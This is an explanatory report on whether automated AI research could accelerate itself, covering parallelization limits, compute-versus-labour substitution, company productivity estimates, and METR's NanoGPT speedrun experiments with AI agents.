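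Human researchers have also duplicated work and got in each other's way, so these estimates already include a penalty for working in parallel. If r is 1.5 and λ is 0.6, β must be 0.4, and each doubling of efficiency makes progress 15 percent faster. If λ is only 0.3, β must be 0.2, and each doubling makes progress 7 percent faster. The loop accelerates in both cases. The acceleration would stop only if the penalty got worse as the population grew far beyond its historical size, and past data can't show whether that will happen.

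### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) presents a thought experiment about how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower and fewer. It compares three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
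| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at such a company now | Level of the world's best 100 |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent one calendar year of work by AIs that think 50 times as fast as people. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If losing speed and staff slows research that much, gaining them should speed it up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The post's best guess is about 20 times as fast.

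The post makes the second increase in workers larger than the first to allow for worsening returns to numbers. It assumes a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers, so five times as many workers provide 3.1 times as much effective labour. Between 4,000 and 200,000 it assumes a λ of 0.3, so fifty times as many provide 3.2 times as much. Combined with the fiftyfold gain in speed, this gives AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, even before counting its better researchers. An estimate of only twentyfold progress therefore already assumes that limited computing power cancels most of the gain. If thinking accounts for half of what drives progress, as Forethought assumes, the speedup would be the square root of 160, or about 13.

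Several objections concern whether the two steps are comparable. A person can hardly get started in a week, but having one year instead of fifty doesn't hold someone back in the same way. SlowCorp would also have 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way to use them. One commenter argued that the fair comparison is a SlowCorp in a world where AI research had always worked like this, and that nobody has useful intuitions about such a world. Another thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The post assumes the AIs are varied enough to avoid this.

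The most important objection is that companies may already have a sensible balance of researchers and computers. If so, adding many researchers might speed up their work only a little, even though losing most of them would slow it a lot. Similarly, a farmer would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but little more with a hundred times as much. The post replies that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, and that researchers kept finding good uses for it. But the leading models grew too, so the number of experiments researchers could run at close to full size may hardly have changed. A commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models.

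### Computing power for experiments

Whether a shortage of computing power would hold back a million AI researchers depends on how many experiments they could replace with better thinking. If every idea needs its own large training run, adding researchers would lengthen the wait for computing power without speeding up the research.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computing power currently matter equally. The table shows how much faster progress would be with more thinking and the same computing power.

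| Elasticity of substitution | 10% more thinking | Twice as much | Ten times as much | A thousand times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 times | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 1.05 times | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 times | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's formula with a parallel fraction of one half, so in that row no amount of thinking can more than double the rate of progress. All three rows give almost the same result for a 10 percent change. A company could therefore understand its present research well and still have little idea what a thousandfold increase in researchers would do.

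The evidence is weak. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from changes in their relative prices was inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Some small experiments predict the behaviour of much larger models, but some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones.

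Greenblatt guessed that AIs with much better judgment than people could make the same computing power more than a hundred times as useful. Greenblatt's reasoning was that the median employee at an AI company probably gets about a tenth as much from computing power as the best employee, and that an AI might exceed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps. This extends a guess about human differences far beyond the human range, but it shows how researchers with better judgment could make up for scarce computing power.

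Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In the table, the answers for twice the researchers range only from 33 to 46 percent more progress, so managers' estimates would have to be very precise to be useful. Randomly giving some teams ten times as many AI researchers would be more informative. It would also cost less than it sounds, because the AI labour could replace human labour in the experiment.

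### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Trammell argues that a constant exponent can't be right for very large populations, whatever its value. A constant λ of 0.4 would imply that about 630 billion times as many engineers could make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results.

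Unlike a second factory, which can double output by making the same goods as the first, a second research team produces almost nothing of value if it repeats the first team's work. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks that people or AIs can do at the same time, and then combine the results.

Trammell calls the means of using research inputs in parallel "parallelization technology". Examples are software for coordinating teams of agents and a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at once. In the model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the parallelization technology. If a company has a million AI researchers but can usefully divide its work among only 50,000, it progresses as if it had 50,000. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, which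 would explain why economists could leave out parallelization technology.

What happens after automation depends on how quickly the technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research inputs grows, the standard model's results still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the overall level of technology, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

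Suppose the number of AI researchers grows tenfold a year, and ideas are getting harder so quickly that a company needs twice as many productive researchers each year just to maintain its pace. If the number it can use also grows tenfold, the limit never matters. If that number triples, progress accelerates, but less than the population suggests. If it only doubles, progress continues at a constant rate while more and more researchers sit idle. (The figures are invented and describe only the first year or so, since faster progress would also use up easy ideas faster.)

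If r is below 1, research on fixed inputs won't explode in Trammell's model either. If r is above 1, the result also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied. Historical estimates of r can therefore help rule out an explosion in this model, but they aren't enough to predict one.

If an improvement takes ten rounds of two-week experiments, and each round depends on the last, it takes 20 weeks however many experiments run at once. Researchers can't avoid this wait by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

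Trammell concedes that AIs may be much easier to coordinate than people, so automation could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold jump in the number a company can use means it reaches the limit two years later. If the usable number also triples every year, the delay is almost four years. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast in less time than that. The limit may therefore determine how far an intelligence explosion goes more than whether one starts. Trammell still expects automated research to accelerate technology greatly.

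In this simplified model, a researcher beyond the limit adds nothing. Real teams usually have some use for an extra member, though in some of the experiments with AI agents, larger teams did worse. The model is also of little use for estimating the effect of smarter AI researchers. Trammell notes that AIs may improve their research judgment much faster than people can, which would speed up progress without adding researchers.

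### Measurements at the AI companies

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. The available figures mostly concern the first two. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. By Amdahl's formula, even if that 26 percent took no time, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup may be larger because AI also helps with the rest.

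Cunningham and colleagues collect several other estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa argues in a post for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Lines of code are an uncertain measure of productivity, though, as Cursor's experience with merge conflicts showed.

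Experiments have become harder to run as the tools have improved. METR (2026) said in February that its newer trial with software developers gave an unreliable result, partly because many refused to do tasks without AI. Those who refuse probably benefit most from AI, so leaving them out makes the speedup look too small. Some of the remaining developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

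Cunningham and colleagues use the reported gains to estimate whether AI progress already accelerates by itself. They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their estimate, software has to become about 15 percent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If r is 1, progress accelerates by itself once each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025. Even a fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points is only about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

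That result is sensitive to r. At 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, and the fourfold gain would just exceed it. A twofold gain comes to 4 percent a point, which is below the threshold at every value of r in the range. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over 16 points may be too low for the newest models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

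### The NanoGPT speedrun

Figures from inside companies combine many kinds of work, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with one goal, to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. The ideas behind those four were fairly shallow, as were many of the recent ideas from humans.

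In July, METR estimated how much human effort each improvement took. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved speed by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and got about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, per 1 percent improvement. The figure is rough because it leaves out much of the time spent on earlier research and general thinking about ideas.

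This cost stayed about the same while training time fell from roughly three minutes to one and a half. Ideas apparently did not get harder to find over that range, which would put β near zero, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. One contributor said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". This gives some support to the view that more thinking would help, but each experiment took only minutes, unlike a training run for a leading model.

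METR then let single agents spend up to $10,000 each over five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. For each model, it estimated the break-even budget, below which the agent achieves more than a person would for the same money. This budget ranged from zero for the older models to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 percent faster. These estimates depend heavily on the cost of human effort. If a person needs $1,000 instead of $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup, the break-even budget for Opus 4.8 drops to $120. Newer models would probably do better.

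For large populations, it matters more that the agents tended to find some improvements early and then very few. The maintainer of the speedrun described most of their changes as "fiddling with knobs". *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares this kind of research to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes those within its reach and a second agent with the same reach finds few left. If this is right, a thousand copies of an agent could find the easy improvements in an hour and then be of little use until a better model arrived.

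### Testing the limit directly

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed time. The results should show at what population size extra agents begin to duplicate work or add coordination overhead, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

Parts of this experiment have been done. METR used the right problem but varied the budget of single agents instead of the number of agents. Wang and colleagues did vary the number, but on other problems. Zhang and colleagues got a sevenfold speedup from 15 workers, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. That is higher than many forecasters assume, but results from 1 to 15 workers are a poor basis for predicting the speedup from a million.

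A full test would have to distinguish the losses due to working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It could compare ten agents working for five days with one agent working for fifty. If both make training 3 percent faster, the limit is probably that such agents can't find more ideas. If the single agent reaches 5 percent and the ten agents reach only 3, working in parallel has reduced the gain by two percentage points. At METR's maximum of $10,000 per agent, testing populations of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 once each for five days would cost about $11 million, most of it for chips.

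In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind the report, Trammell suggests a cheaper approach that uses the history of the speedrun. If two improvements work independently, different researchers could have found them at the same time. If the later one helps only when the earlier one is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order. The code for every record is public, so a researcher could remove early improvements one at a time and check whether the later ones still speed up training.
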